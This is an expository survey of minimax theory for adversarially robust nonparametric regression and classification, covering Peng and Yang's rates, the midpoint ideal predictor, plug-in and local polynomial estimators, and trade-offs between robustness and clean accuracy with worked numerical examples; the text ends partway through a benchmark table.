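A defender needs to know the true data distribution to find the ideal adversarial predictor, but usually has only $n$ examples and a class of distributions that could have produced them. The benchmark is then the minimax estimator for that class. Peng and Yang worked out this benchmark for nonparametric regression, first for the largest error at any input (2024) and then for average errors as well (2025).

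### Regression under a test-time attack

As before, $f$ is the true function, and the clean training pairs follow $Y_i=f(X_i)+\xi_i$ with noise $\xi_i$. In the 2025 paper, the inputs fill the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ with a density that stays between two positive constants, so no region goes without data. The noise averages zero at every input, and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The perturbation set $A(X)$ contains $X$ and extends no further than $r$ from it, and the adversarial risk of an estimator $\hat f$ is

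$$R_A(\hat f,f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{X'\in A(X)}\big|\hat f(X')-f(X)\big|^q\Big].$$

For squared error ($q=2$), this definition gives the attacker everything that is possible without seeing the future outcome $Y$. For a given $X$ and any choice of $X'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(X')-Y)^2\,\big|\,X\big]=\big(\hat f(X')-f(X)\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[\xi^2\,\big|\,X\big],$$

and the attacker has no influence on the noise term. The attack that maximizes the expected prediction error is therefore also the one that moves the prediction furthest from $f(X)$.

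Suppose $f(X)=0$, the outcome is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the attacker can push the prediction anywhere between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. An attacker who doesn't know the outcome can raise the expected squared error from $1$ to $1.25$, while one who knows the outcome can always push the prediction away from it and raise the error to $1.5^2=2.25$.

Even without $Y$, the attacker needs to know $f$ or estimate it well to find the worst $X'$. If that is unrealistic, Peng and Yang suggest reading the risk as a measure of robustness, the worst degradation that could happen. They also connect it to TRADES, a widely used training method that adds the clean prediction error to the largest change an attacker can cause in the output. If $T$ is this sum for squared error, with equal weights, then

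$$\tfrac15\big(T-\mathbb{E}\,\xi^2\big)\le R_A(\hat f,f)\le 2\big(T-\mathbb{E}\,\xi^2\big).$$

### The ideal predictor when the function is known

The 2024 paper uses the sup-norm, which takes the largest error over all inputs instead of the average. The attacker may add any $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ to an input, as long as the result stays in the domain. The set is the same for every input, but the attacker can pick a different member of it each time. A predictor $g$ then has the loss

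$$L_\Delta(f,g)=\sup_{x}\ \sup_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \big|f(x)-g(x+\delta)\big|.$$

When $f$ is known, we can find the best $g$ by looking at the problem from the predictor's side. The predictor sees only the attacked input $x'$, and the original could have been any $x$ with $x'-x\in\Delta$. Both operations in the formula are suprema, so we can swap them and first take the largest error over all the originals that could lie behind a given $x'$. Let $M(x')$ and $m(x')$ be the highest and lowest values of $f$ among those originals. (If $f$ doesn't attain them, they are the supremum and infimum.) The predictor must give one answer for all of them, and its largest error is

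$$\max\big\{|M-g|,\,|m-g|\big\}=\Big|\frac{M+m}{2}-g\Big|+\frac{M-m}{2}.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $g$, and it is zero when $g$ is the midpoint. The ideal adversarial predictor and its loss are therefore

$$g^*(x')=\frac{M(x')+m(x')}{2},\qquad L^*_\Delta(f)=\frac12\,\sup_{x'}\big[M(x')-m(x')\big].$$

For example, let $f(x)=\sqrt x$ on $[0,1]$, and let the attacker move inputs by up to 0.02. If the attacked input is 0.02, the original could be anywhere from 0 to 0.04, where $f$ ranges from 0 to 0.2. The midpoint rule predicts 0.1, so it is wrong by at most 0.1, which is also its largest error at any input. The true function predicts $\sqrt{0.02}\approx0.141$, which is wrong by 0.141 if the original was 0. So $f$ isn't the best predictor under attack, even when we know it exactly.

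If the slope of $f$ never exceeds $L$, the ideal loss is at most $L$ times half the diameter of $\Delta$, so it shrinks as the attack gets smaller. If $f$ jumps from 0 to 1, the ideal loss is ½ for any attack, however small, that can move inputs across the jump in both directions.

The midpoint rule is specific to the sup-norm. When the loss averages over inputs, we can't swap the expectation and the supremum, and the best answer at $x'$ also depends on how common each possible original input is.

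### Minimax rates when the function is unknown

For any class of functions and any closed set $\Delta$ that contains 0, Peng and Yang show that the minimax sup-norm risk under attack has the same order as the sum of the minimax risk without an attack and the largest ideal loss $L^*_\Delta(f)$ of any function in the class. The minimax risk under attack is at least the first quantity because an attacker can leave the inputs alone, and at least the second because no estimator can beat the ideal predictor. It is therefore at least the larger of the two, which is at least half their sum. This gives the lower bound, and the upper bound comes from an estimator described below.

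The 2025 paper extends this to average errors for Hölder classes, which limit how abruptly a function can change. For smoothness $\beta\le1$, the class contains the bounded functions that satisfy $|f(x)-f(z)|\le C\|x-z\|^\beta$. Functions with $\beta=1$ have slopes of at most $C$, while $\beta=\tfrac12$ also allows functions such as $\sqrt x$ that are infinitely steep at a point. For $\beta>1$, the function has bounded derivatives up to the largest order below $\beta$, and the highest of these satisfies a similar inequality. The minimax rate is

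$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{P}\ R_A(\hat f,f)\ \asymp\ r^{\,q(1\wedge\beta)}+n^{-\frac{q\beta}{2\beta+d}},\qquad 1\le q<\infty.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\inf_{\hat f}$ picks the best procedure for turning a sample into an estimate, and $\sup_P$ picks the data distribution in the class that is hardest for it.
- $\asymp$ means that the two sides are equal up to constant factors that don't depend on $n$.
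- $r$ is the longest move the attacker can make, in Euclidean distance.
- $q$ is the power to which the risk raises errors, and $1\wedge\beta$ is the smaller of 1 and $\beta$.
- $d$ is the number of input features, and $n$ is the number of training examples.

The clean term, $n^{-q\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, is the classical rate without an attack. For $\beta\le1$, it comes from averaging the outcomes in a window of width $h$ around each input. The function changes by up to about $h^\beta$ within the window, and the average of about $nh^d$ noisy outcomes has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$. These two quantities balance at $h=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, where both are $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. Smoother functions need local polynomials instead of averages, but the balance is the same.

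The attack term, $r^{q(1\wedge\beta)}$, is the $q$-th power of the most that a function in the class can change over a distance of $r$. For the sup-norm, the rate is $r^{1\wedge\beta}+(n/\log n)^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. The logarithm appears because the estimator has to be accurate at every input at once.

With $\beta=d=1$, $q=2$ and $n=1000$, the rate is $r^2+n^{-2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the values are:

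| Attack size $r$ | Attack term | Clean term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The two terms are equal at the critical attack size of 0.1. An attack of size 0.05 barely affects the risk because the error from limited data is already larger, while an attack of size 0.3 raises the risk tenfold.

The critical size falls as the sample grows. With a million examples it is 0.01, so an attack of size 0.05 now dominates. For this attack, the terms are equal at $n=0.05^{-3}=8000$, and data beyond that brings little improvement.

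In general, the critical size is $n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ for $\beta\le1$ and $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ for $\beta>1$. For $d=1$ and $n=1000$ it first rises with smoothness and then falls:

| Smoothness $\beta$ | Critical attack size |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.046 |

Peng and Yang explain the turning point at $\beta=1$. Up to that point, more smoothness reduces the attack's damage faster than it reduces the clean error. Beyond it, the class still contains functions with slopes of order 1, so an attack of size $r$ changes their values by about $r$. The clean error keeps shrinking as smoothness increases, so smaller attacks become large relative to it.

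More input features have the opposite effect, because they slow the clean rate without changing the exponent of $r$. With $\beta=1$, $d=10$ and $n=1000$, the critical size is $1000^{-1/12}\approx0.56$, more than half the side of the cube. The estimator is so inaccurate on clean data that only an attack larger than this changes the rate.

### Why accuracy on average is not enough

To prove that the rate is achievable, Peng and Yang split the error at the attacked input into the estimator's own error and the change in the true function:

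$$R_A(\hat f,f)\le2^{q-1}\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{X'\in A(X)}\big|\hat f(X')-f(X')\big|^q+2^{q-1}\,\mathbb{E}\sup_{X'\in A(X)}\big|f(X')-f(X)\big|^q.$$

The change in the true function doesn't depend on the estimator and is at most of order $r^{q(1\wedge\beta)}$. The remaining term is the largest estimation error within the attacker's reach, averaged over test inputs. To keep this term small, an estimator has to be accurate throughout each neighborhood, which a low average error doesn't guarantee.

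The example makes the gap as wide as possible. The inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, the true function is zero everywhere, and the attacker can move an input by only $r=e^{-n}$. The estimator outputs 1 at about $e^n$ equally spaced points and 0 elsewhere. A new input has zero probability of landing exactly on one of these points, so the clean risk is zero, the best possible. But the attacker can always move an input to one of them, because every input lies within $e^{-n}$ of such a point. The adversarial risk is therefore 1 for any sample size. With $n=10$, there are about 22,000 such points, and the attacker needs to move an input by less than 0.00005.

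The true function in this example is constant, so the ideal loss is zero and any loss comes entirely from the estimator. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) studies how exact fits to noisy training data can also be suboptimal under small attacks.

### Why no estimator can do better

The clean term is a lower bound because an attacker can always leave the inputs unchanged. For the attack term, Peng and Yang build a function $f_0$ whose value the attacker can change by about $r^{1\wedge\beta}$ at a large share of inputs. For $\beta\le1$, $f_0$ is a row of bumps. Each bump has a flat bottom, a climb, a flat top and a descent, and each of these four parts has length $2r$. With $\beta=\tfrac12$, $r=0.02$ and a smoothness constant of 2, there are six bumps, each 0.16 wide and 0.2 high. For $\beta>1$, one smooth slope across the domain is enough.

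Now let $\hat u(x)$ and $\hat l(x)$ be the highest and lowest outputs of an estimator within $A(x)$. By the same algebra as for the midpoint rule, with the estimator and the true function in exchanged roles,

$$\sup_{x'\in A(x)}\big|\hat f(x')-f_0(x)\big|=\Big|f_0(x)-\frac{\hat u(x)+\hat l(x)}{2}\Big|+\frac{\hat u(x)-\hat l(x)}{2}.$$

An estimator that follows $f_0$ closely must vary with it, and the attacker turns half of that variation into error. A flat estimator avoids this but is far from $f_0$ on clean inputs. In both cases the error is at least a constant times $r^{1\wedge\beta}$.

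The function has flat tops and bottoms because, if it reached its peaks only at single points, an estimator could cut off the peaks with almost no increase in average error.

This dilemma applies even to a learner who knows $f_0$, so more data can't remove the attack term. The proof covers the clean and attack terms in one argument by surrounding $f_0$ with a large family of slightly different functions that a learner can't tell apart using $n$ noisy examples. This is a localized version of Fano's method, a standard tool for such bounds. In ordinary regression, the family can surround the zero function, but here that function is too flat to produce the attack term.

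The lower bound requires the attacker to be able to shift inputs by a distance of order $r$ along at least one fixed direction, except near the edge of the cube. Otherwise, the perturbation sets can have almost any shape. So an attacker who can change only one feature does as much damage, up to a constant, as one who can change all of them.

### The hardest function in the class and the actual one

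Minimax rates describe the hardest function in the class, but the true function may be much easier. If $f$ is constant, moving an input doesn't change the right answer, so the midpoint rule has no loss under any attack. The class bound still includes the full attack term, because the class contains functions as steep as the smoothness condition allows.

The sup-norm formulas show the size of the difference. With $\beta=d=1$, $n=1000$ and $r=0.3$, the clean term is $(\log n/n)^{1/3}\approx0.19$, again ignoring constants. The table adds the ideal loss under attack for three functions whose slopes are at most 1.

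| True function | Ideal loss under attack | Clean term plus ideal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.19 |
| Straight line with slope 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Straight line with slope 1 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The class bound is 0.49 whichever of these functions is the true one, because a learner who doesn't know $f$ can't rule out the steepest line in advance. But no opponent chooses $f$, so the bound can be far too pessimistic for the true function.

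The attack term $r^{1\wedge\beta}$ can also be too optimistic if the learner has chosen the wrong class. A function with a jump belongs to no Hölder class, and its ideal loss is at least about half the height of the jump under any attack that can cross the jump from both sides. No estimator can then achieve the protection that the attack term implies.

### Shape and direction of the attack

In an isotropic class, functions meet the same smoothness condition in every direction. The shape of the attacker's perturbation set then has no effect on the rate. Attackers usually face a limit $b$ on an $\ell_p$ norm of the perturbation, such as its Euclidean length ($p=2$) or the largest change to any feature ($p=\infty$). The longest Euclidean move within such a limit is

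$$d^{\max(0,\,1/2-1/p)}\,b,$$

which lies between $b$ and $\sqrt d\,b$. The accepted version of the 2024 paper therefore states that $p$ doesn't matter up to a constant that may depend on $d$ and $\beta$. An earlier version had omitted this qualification.

The constant can be large. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a limit on the largest change to any one value allows the image to move about 55 times as far in Euclidean distance as a Euclidean limit of the same size. With $\beta=1$ and $q=2$, this can multiply the attack term by 3,072. The rate describes how the risk changes as the sample grows or the attack shrinks, but we can't use it to compare two norms on a fixed image problem.

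Direction does affect the rate in anisotropic classes, where functions may be smoother along some features than along others. Peng and Yang consider functions that satisfy

$$|f(x)-f(z)|\le\sum_{i=1}^{d}L_i\,|x_i-z_i|^{\beta_i},\qquad 0<\beta_i\le1.$$

If $r_i$ is the width of the perturbation set along feature $i$, the minimax sup-norm rate is

$$\Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{\frac{\bar\beta}{2\bar\beta+d}}+\max_i\ r_i^{\beta_i},\qquad \bar\beta=\frac{d}{\sum_i1/\beta_i}.$$

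The clean term depends on the harmonic mean $\bar\beta$ of the smoothness values, and the attack term depends on the most damaging feature. Suppose two features have $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=\tfrac12$, and the attacker can change one of them within a range of 0.01. The attack term is 0.01 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second. In an isotropic class with the same average smoothness, $\bar\beta=\tfrac23$, it would be about 0.046 for either feature. An attacker confined to a smooth direction therefore does less damage than one would predict from the average smoothness.

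### Three estimators

The plug-in estimator from the 2024 paper imitates the midpoint rule. The learner first fits any estimator $\tilde f$ to the clean data, then replaces its output at each $x'$ with the midpoint of the highest and lowest values of $\tilde f$ among the possible originals. Its sup-norm risk satisfies

$$R_\Delta(f,\hat f_{\text{plug-in}})\le R(f,\tilde f)+L^*_\Delta(f),$$

where $R(f,\tilde f)$ is the clean sup-norm risk of the first-stage fit. If $\tilde f$ is within 0.05 of $f$ everywhere, its highest and lowest values in any neighborhood are also within 0.05 of those of $f$. So is the midpoint, and the attack adds only the ideal loss.

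The bound on the plug-in estimator's risk includes the ideal loss of the actual function $f$, so it is smaller when $f$ is easy. For a constant $f$, the estimator's risk under attack is at most the clean risk of $\tilde f$. The estimator is also minimax optimal over the whole class whenever $\tilde f$ is minimax optimal on clean data. However, the learner must know $\Delta$, and the midpoint step can reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

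The piecewise local polynomial estimator from the 2025 paper also covers average errors. It divides the cube into cells and fits one polynomial per cell, by weighted least squares, to the training examples within a distance $h$ of the cell's center. A small penalty keeps the fit stable when a neighborhood contains too few examples. For average errors, the bandwidth $h$ and the width of the cells are of order

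$$h\asymp\max\big\{r,\ n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}\big\}.$$

Since the cells are at least about as wide as the attacker's reach, each perturbation set touches only a limited number of them. The attacker can therefore choose among only a few polynomials, and the isolated bad points of the $e^{-n}$ example can't occur. Widening the neighborhoods for a strong attack loses details of $f$ smaller than $r$, but the added error is at most of order $r^\beta$, which is no larger than the order of the attack term.

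With $\beta=d=1$ and $n=1000$, the bandwidth is about 0.1 for $r=0.05$, the same as without an attack, and about 0.3 for $r=0.3$. For smoother functions, an attack can dominate the risk without requiring a different bandwidth. With $\beta=2$ and $d=1$, the attack term dominates the risk from $r\approx0.06$, but the bandwidth doesn't need to grow until $r\approx0.25$.

This estimator requires $r$ and $\beta$, which a learner rarely knows. The adaptive version chooses the bandwidth from the data with Lepski's method. For each cell, it computes fits with a range of bandwidths and selects the largest bandwidth whose fit agrees with those at all smaller bandwidths, apart from differences that noise could explain. Widening a neighborhood reduces noise but eventually blurs the function, and a disagreement beyond the noise level is a sign of this blurring.

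| Estimator | What the learner must know | Guarantee under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | The perturbation set, and whatever the first-stage fit needs | Clean sup-norm risk plus the ideal loss of the actual function |
| Piecewise local polynomial | $r$ and $\beta$ | Minimax rate, for average errors and the sup-norm |
| Adaptive version | An upper limit on $\beta$ | Minimax rate for the sup-norm, and within a logarithmic factor of it for average errors |

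The adaptive version does not need to know $r$ because an estimator that is accurate everywhere is accurate within every perturbation set, whatever its size. Requiring accuracy everywhere introduces a logarithmic factor, so the clean term for average errors becomes $(n/\log n)^{-q\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. In the example with $n=1000$ and squared error, this term rises from 0.010 to 0.036. Peng and Yang leave open whether an estimator that knows neither $r$ nor $\beta$ can avoid the logarithmic factor.

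For other function classes, adapting to an unknown $r$ can be impossible. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study Sobolev classes, which limit the size of a function's derivatives on average instead of at every point. For squared error and smoothness $s$, the minimax rate has the familiar form $r^{2\min(1,s)}+n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$. But when $s\le d/2$, the class contains functions with infinitely high peaks. Near such a peak, an estimator built without knowing $r$ would have to take ever higher values as the sample grows, and an attacker could move all nearby inputs there. If $r$ is known, the estimator can flatten the peak by filtering out variation on scales smaller than $r$. For known $r$, they construct an estimator that adapts to an unknown $s$ and is optimal up to a power of $\log n$. They also prove that an idealized model of very wide neural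 networks reaches the minimax rate if training stops early enough.

None of these estimators uses adversarial training, the standard defense for neural networks, and it is still unknown whether adversarial training is minimax optimal. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (Imaizumi, 2023) gives reason to doubt it by showing that ordinary adversarial training can make a neural-network estimator inconsistent, meaning that its error doesn't vanish as the sample grows. A corrected version reaches the optimal sup-norm rate on clean data.

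### Simulations of the plug-in estimator

Peng and Yang compared the plug-in estimator with two alternatives on simulated data with two input features and 200 or 500 training examples. The baseline was ordinary local linear regression, which was also the plug-in's first stage. The other alternative put a ridge penalty of $r^2$ on the local slopes to approximate adversarial training. They varied the attack size from 0 to 0.1 and repeated each setting 100 times.

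The plug-in estimator had a clear advantage over both. The paper gives numbers for one setting, in which $f$ is the distance from the center of the square, the attacker can change both features by up to $r$, and $n=200$:

| Method | Adversarial risk (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Local linear regression | 0.0273 (0.001) |
| With ridge penalty | 0.0271 (0.001) |
| Plug-in | 0.0221 (0.001) |

The plug-in's risk is 19% below the baseline, a difference of several standard errors, while the ridge penalty has no detectable effect. Peng and Yang explain that the penalty flattens the fit around each point separately but doesn't stop the estimate from changing between points.

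The text gives the attack size for these numbers as $r=0.5$, but the stated range and the plot axes end at 0.1. The intended value may be 0.05, although the risks are too low for that as well if they are sup-norm errors. Near a corner of the square, the function varies by 0.14 within a box that reaches 0.05 in each direction, so even the ideal predictor has a loss of at least 0.07. Perhaps the simulations used squared errors. The comparison between methods is still informative, but the absolute values can't be used to check the theory.

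The curves fit the predicted patterns better. For $f=\sqrt{x_1x_2}$, which has smoothness ½, the risk rises steeply at first and then more slowly, like $\sqrt r$. For the distance function, the risk rises roughly linearly.

Two further settings use $f=\sqrt{x_1}+0.1x_2-0.5$ and an attack that is sixteen times as wide along one feature as along the other. In the plots, the attack does much more damage when its wide side lies along $x_1$, the feature in which $f$ is steeper, as the midpoint formula predicts. At $r=0.1$, the ideal loss is about 0.45 in that case and 0.15 when the wide side lies along $x_2$.

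### Classification and linear models

A small move that changes the true value only slightly in regression can carry an input across the decision boundary in classification and reverse the answer. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) derives minimax rates for binary classification under a pointwise attack with Euclidean budget $r$. It measures the excess of the adversarial risk over the Bayes error on clean data. Up to a factor of two, this equals the classifier's excess error on clean data plus the share of inputs that have both labels within distance $r$.

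The optimal rate again has a clean term and an attack term. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of a positive label at $x$, $\beta$ its smoothness, and $\alpha$ an exponent such that the share of inputs with $|\eta(x)-\tfrac12|\le t$ is at most of order $t^\alpha$. When $\alpha\beta<1$, the attack term is

$$r^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}}.$$

The attack term is $r$ when $\alpha\beta>1$ and has an extra logarithm when $\alpha\beta=1$ and $\beta>1$. If smoothness differs between features, the attack term depends on the least smooth feature, as in regression with a ball-shaped attack.

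The exponent comes from small regions where the more likely label differs from the one around them. In a region of width $h$, $\eta$ differs from ½ by about $h^\beta$. A classifier that ignores the region loses about $h^{\beta+1}$ in clean accuracy. A classifier that keeps it loses about $r$, because inputs within $r$ of the region's edge are exposed to attack. Keeping the region is better only if it is wider than about $r^{1/(\beta+1)}$. The classifier that reaches the optimal rate therefore uses a bandwidth of at least this order, whereas regression needs only $r$. With $\beta=1$ and $r=0.01$, the classifier smooths over a distance of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

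With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ as well, the attack term is $0.01^{0.75}\approx0.032$, more than three times $r$, because the hardest distribution has several islands. Zhang and colleagues prove that a term of this order remains even if the learner knows the distribution. They contrast their rate with a 2021 result by Xing and colleagues, in which the attack term is $r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}$, or 0.001 with the same numbers. That result covers random perturbations and attacks that don't depend on the fitted classifier.

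Most earlier minimax results under attack concern linear models. As Peng and Yang recount, Schmidt and colleagues in 2018 and Dan and colleagues in 2020 derived rates for linear classification with Bernoulli and Gaussian mixture data, and Dohmatob obtained similar results in 2024 under weaker assumptions. These papers compare a classifier's error with that of the best linear classifier under the same attack. Both classifiers suffer the unavoidable part of the attack's damage, so it cancels, and the difference in error can go to zero as the sample grows even if the attack doesn't shrink. The regression rates above compare the estimator with the true function instead, and the attack term stays. Xing and colleagues showed in 2021 that ridge regression achieves the optimal rate for linear regression with normally distributed inputs and a Euclidean budget if its penalty depends on the size of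 the attack.

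## What robustness costs on clean data

Predictors designed to withstand attacks, such as the midpoint rule, differ from the predictor that is best on clean data, so they lose some accuracy when there is no attack. The size of the loss depends on the data, the kind of attack and the attack budget. The loss can be calculated exactly for three small problems.

### A jump in the true function

Suppose the true function is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, inputs are uniform on $[-1,1]$, and an attacker can move each input by up to 0.1. A predictor equal to the true function makes no error on clean data. Under attack, it is wrong by 1 on every input within 0.1 of the jump. These are 10% of inputs, so the adversarial squared error is 0.10.

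The midpoint rule predicts ½ between −0.1 and 0.1 and agrees with the true function elsewhere. On clean data, 10% of inputs have a squared error of ¼, so the average is 0.025. The attacker can move any input within 0.2 of the jump into the middle band, but not out the other side. These inputs make up 20% of the total, so the adversarial squared error is $0.2\cdot\tfrac14=0.05$, half of what it was.

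No other predictor does better under this attack, because the attacker can always shift positive inputs left by 0.1 and negative inputs right by 0.1. The middle band then contains 20% of all inputs, with true values of 0 and 1 equally common at every point. A predictor that outputs $g$ at such a point has an average squared error of $\tfrac12[g^2+(1-g)^2]$, which is at least ¼.

A predictor can get most of the protection while adding much less clean error than full protection does. Suppose the predictor answers $c$ in the left half of the band and $1-c$ in the right half, with $0\le c\le\tfrac12$. Its clean error is $0.1c^2$ and its adversarial error is $0.1[c^2+(1-c)^2]$. Moving from no protection ($c=0$) to full protection ($c=\tfrac12$) raises the clean error from 0 to 0.025 and lowers the adversarial error from 0.1 to 0.05. At $c=\tfrac14$ the errors are 0.00625 and 0.0625, which is three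 quarters of the reduction in adversarial error for a quarter of the increase in clean error.

### Weakly predictive features

Robustness can lower a classifier's accuracy on clean data when an attacker can cancel useful features. Suppose a positive and a negative class are equally common and follow $\mathcal N(\mu,I)$ and $\mathcal N(-\mu,I)$, with ten features. In the positive class, the first feature has mean 1 and the other nine have mean 0.3. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.3.

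Consider linear classifiers that give the first feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of $w\ge0$. With $\Phi$ again the standard normal distribution function, the error rates are

$$\text{clean: }\Phi\Big(-\frac{1+2.7w}{\sqrt{1+9w^2}}\Big),\qquad \text{under attack: }\Phi\Big(-\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{1+9w^2}}\Big).$$

The weak features together add $2.7w$ to the average score of the correct class, and the attack removes exactly that amount, so under attack they contribute only noise.

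| Weight on each weak feature | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (best on clean data) | 8.9% | 30.1% |
| 0.1 | 11.2% | 25.1% |
| 0 (best under attack) | 15.9% | 24.2% |

Dropping the weak features raises the clean error by 7 points and lowers the adversarial error by 6. Keeping them at a weight of 0.1 achieves most of that reduction in adversarial error and raises the clean error by only a third as much.

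The trade-off disappears if the attacker has a Euclidean budget. With a Euclidean limit of 0.3, the attacker can no longer shift all ten features by 0.3 at once, and the classifier that is best on clean data has an adversarial error of 14.8%, compared with 24.2% for the classifier without the weak features. The smaller attack explains only part of this result, because keeping the weak features is still better at a Euclidean budget of 0.95, the length of the longest move the attacker could make in the original problem. At that budget, the error is 34.6% with the weak features and 48.0% without them.

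### The same budget against two kinds of attack

The third problem compares pointwise and distributional defenses. Let $y=x+\text{noise}$, where $x$ and the noise are independent standard normal variables, and let the predictor output $\theta x$. The clean risk is $1+(1-\theta)^2$, which is smallest at $\theta=1$. The risk formulas derived earlier for linear regression give the slope that minimizes each adversarial risk for a budget of 0.5.

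| Slope | Best for | Clean risk | Pointwise risk | $W_2$ risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean data | 1.00 | 2.048 | 2.250 |
| 0.52 | Pointwise attack | 1.23 | 1.758 | 1.874 |
| 0.42 | $W_2$ attack | 1.33 | 1.767 | 1.866 |

Both defenses flatten the line, because a smaller slope gives the attacker less influence on the prediction. At equal budgets, the distributional defense is more conservative, with a clean risk 0.33 above the minimum, compared with 0.23 for the pointwise defense.

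The more conservative slope of 0.42 lowers the $W_2$ risk by only 0.008 compared with a slope of 0.52, but adds 0.10 to the clean risk. Near its minimum, the $W_2$ risk hardly changes with the slope, while the clean risk keeps rising as the slope falls.

As the earlier comparison showed, the same budget lets the two attacks move the data by different amounts. A $W_2$ budget of about 0.435 gives the same slope as a pointwise budget of 0.5, so lowering the $W_2$ budget removes the additional loss on clean data. Once the budget reaches about 0.71 for the $W_2$ attack or 0.89 for the pointwise attack, the corresponding defense sets the slope to zero and its predictions no longer depend on the input.

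### Trade-off curves for distributional attacks

A predictor is Pareto-optimal if no other predictor in its class lowers the clean risk or the adversarial risk without raising the other. The clean and adversarial risks of these predictors form a trade-off curve. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* derives such curves for $W_2$ attacks in three models. It assumes unlimited data, so the curves exclude any increase in risk that comes from having too few examples.

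In linear regression, minimizing $\lambda\cdot(\text{clean risk})+(\text{adversarial risk})$ for each $\lambda\ge0$ traces the curve. The solution is either zero or

$$\theta_\lambda=(\Sigma+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\mathbb E[yx],\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top],$$

which is ridge regression with a penalty $\gamma$ that depends on the budget and on $\lambda$. In the one-feature problem above, $\gamma\approx1.37$ at $\lambda=0$, which gives the slope of $1/2.37\approx0.42$.

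The curves start at the predictor that is best on clean data. If the true coefficients are $\theta_0$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the clean risk there is $\sigma^2$ and the adversarial risk is $(\sigma+\varepsilon\|\theta_0\|)^2$, however strongly the features are correlated. Correlation affects the other end, where the predictor is best under attack. In the experiments with ten features, both risks at that end first rise and then fall as correlation increases. A larger budget lengthens the curve, so the most accurate and the most robust predictors differ more.

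For two normally distributed classes and linear classifiers, the result depends on how the attacker measures distance. If the distance is Euclidean and the features are independent with equal variances, the curve is a single point because one classifier is best for both risks. The paper's introduction claims this for Euclidean attacks in general, but the proof covers only independent features with equal variances.

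A two-feature example shows why that condition matters. Suppose the means are 1 and 0.1 and the standard deviations are also 1 and 0.1, so the features are equally informative on clean data. The best clean classifier gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first and has a clean error of 7.9%. A pointwise attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.3 raises the error to 76%, because a small change to the second feature has a large effect on the score. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a clean error of 15.9% and an adversarial error of 24.2%.

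The classification curves may also be incomplete. The derivation treats the 0-1 loss as convex, which it isn't. Minimizing weighted sums of the risks can miss Pareto-optimal classifiers when the set of attainable risks isn't convex.

The third model is a two-layer neural network with random first-layer weights that learns a quadratic function of ten inputs. The experiments use widths from 250 to 1,000 and a first-order approximation of the adversarial risk, so the results apply only to weak attacks. Wider networks have lower clean and adversarial risks, but the trade-off curve between the two risks doesn't get shorter, so a larger network does not remove the conflict in this model.

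### Is the trade-off inherent?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) argued that some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarizes this result as a conflict that arises under certain data distributions. It also describes Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that some features predict the label well but are sensitive to small perturbations. The nine weak features in the classification example fit this description. No training method can achieve both the 8.9% clean error and the 24.2% adversarial error, because different classifiers reach them.

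In the same year, Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES together with a way to split the adversarial error. One part is the clean error, and the other is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can turn into errors. In the ten-feature example, the best clean classifier has $8.9\%+21.2\%$, and the best classifier under attack has $15.9\%+8.3\%$. TRADES minimizes a smooth version of this sum,

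$$\mathbb E\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\sup_{x'\in A(x)}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big],$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. In the second term, the network's own output on the clean input takes the place of the label. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stable predictions and less on clean accuracy.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, argued in 2020 that the trade-off is avoidable when the classes are well separated. If inputs with different labels are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier can give every point within $\varepsilon$ of a class that class's label. Its clean error and its pointwise adversarial error are then both zero. Normally distributed classes overlap, so they never meet this condition.

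The two positions concern different distributions, so they don't contradict each other. The disagreement is about which kind of distribution real images have, and whether a training method can find the ideal classifier from a limited sample. Distances within a data set can't settle the first question, because any finite set is separated at some small budget as long as no identical inputs have different labels, even when the underlying classes overlap.

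Separation also protects less against an attacker with a shared budget, who can still move a small fraction of the inputs to the decision boundary.

In smooth regression, minimax theory rules out a trade-off in convergence rates. The adaptive estimator described earlier is accurate everywhere, so it reaches the best rate both on clean data and under attack, up to a logarithmic factor for average errors. Constant factors and the best predictor for a particular function can still differ between the two settings.

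In practice, robust neural networks are much less accurate on clean data than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with the published accuracies of ordinary networks that had the same architecture or, where no published figure existed, a similar one.

| Data set and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap, same or similar architecture | Mean gap, same architecture only |
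|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.49% | −7.59 points | −7.92 points |
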